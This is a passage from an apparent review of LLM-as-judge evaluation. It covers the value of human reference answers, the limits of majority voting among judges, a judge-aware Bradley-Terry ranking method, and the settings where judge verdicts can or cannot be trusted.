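Seeing a human-written answer probably helps the judge most when that answer contains information any good reply needs. The gain for writing prompts is surprising, since a request for a poem about tacos has many good answers, but the example may show the judge what people find appealing. For brainstorming, a human-written answer may make the judge favour one person's ideas, as a rubric can.

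### Using several judges

Combining judges' votes helps only if the judges make different mistakes. In PRIMEAPE, a majority vote of the five best judges scored 48.9 on a measure of accuracy, slightly below the best single judge at 49.4. Those five agreed with each other (kappa 0.46) more than with people (0.28). In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests preferences about advertising in replies, a vote by eight judges did worse than one small model trained on human preferences.

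Statistical models can do better than a simple vote by estimating how each judge behaves. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, extend the Bradley-Terry formula. For judge k, the log of the odds that A beats B is:

γk(μA − μB) + (dkA − dkB)

Here μ (mu) is a model's consensus score, and γk is how strongly the judge follows the consensus. The last two terms are the judge's own leanings towards A and B. The method estimates these leanings from patterns that several judges and models share.

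In the researchers' example, reply A to a coding question is correct but brief, while reply B is polished but has a fatal bug. An expert judge prefers A 62% of the time, but two general judges each prefer it only 15% of the time. Pooled, the three prefer A in just 31% of comparisons, and more votes would only make the wrong answer look more certain. The new method still ranks B first in the consensus but shows that one judge disagrees, and the evaluator has to know that this judge is the expert.

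On the Chatbot Arena dataset, the method predicted 65% of new judgements correctly, compared with 58% for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. It was also more robust when the researchers added judges that voted at random. Shared bias is harder to correct. If every judge likes long replies, that preference becomes part of the consensus. When the researchers added a biased source with about as many comparisons as all the other judges combined, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.17 with the original.

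Cao and colleagues correct for priorities directly by keeping a judge's assessments of each quality and using human or other reference labels to learn how much each quality should count. This raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0%, and a few hundred labels were enough for much of the gain. But the weights are the same for everyone in a dataset, so opposite tastes can cancel out, as they can with style control.

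### Where the evidence supports using a judge

A judge is most useful for finding large differences on prompts where people mostly want the same thing. A developer could have a judge compare a model's new version with the old one overnight, and reject the new version if it loses 70% of clear tasks. The judge should see each pair of answers in both orders and come from a model family unrelated to the one being tested, and people should check a sample of its verdicts.

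The same judge can't reliably order the leading models. In November 2026, Arena's top model had a win rate of about 56% against the 30th, 6 points above even. A judge's preference of 5 to 11 points for its own model family could erase that margin or more than double it. According to Jha, even the choice between crowdworkers and experts typically shifts a model's win rate by about 2 points. Jha estimates an 86% chance that this would change the ranking of a list of ten models.

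The evidence also doesn't support using a judge to estimate how many people prefer a reply, work out what a particular user wanted, or decide whether a clarifying question was worthwhile. UPHELD is another reason for caution because its single judges' scores barely correlated with people's ratings of whether a reply was a reasonable way to continue.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest removing divisive prompts from tests with model judges, or scoring them separately. Removing them makes the verdicts easier to defend but, like Arena-Hard's filter, leaves out many users whose objective is implicit. Scoring them separately keeps those users in the test, and model judges can help choose which replies to show human raters. Cao and colleagues showed seven people 21 pairs of replies on which model judges had disagreed, and two raters chose the same winner only 57.6% of the time. The pairs were hand-picked,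 so the figure is only suggestive, but an evaluator with money for a few hundred human votes could start with the pairs on which model judges disagree.
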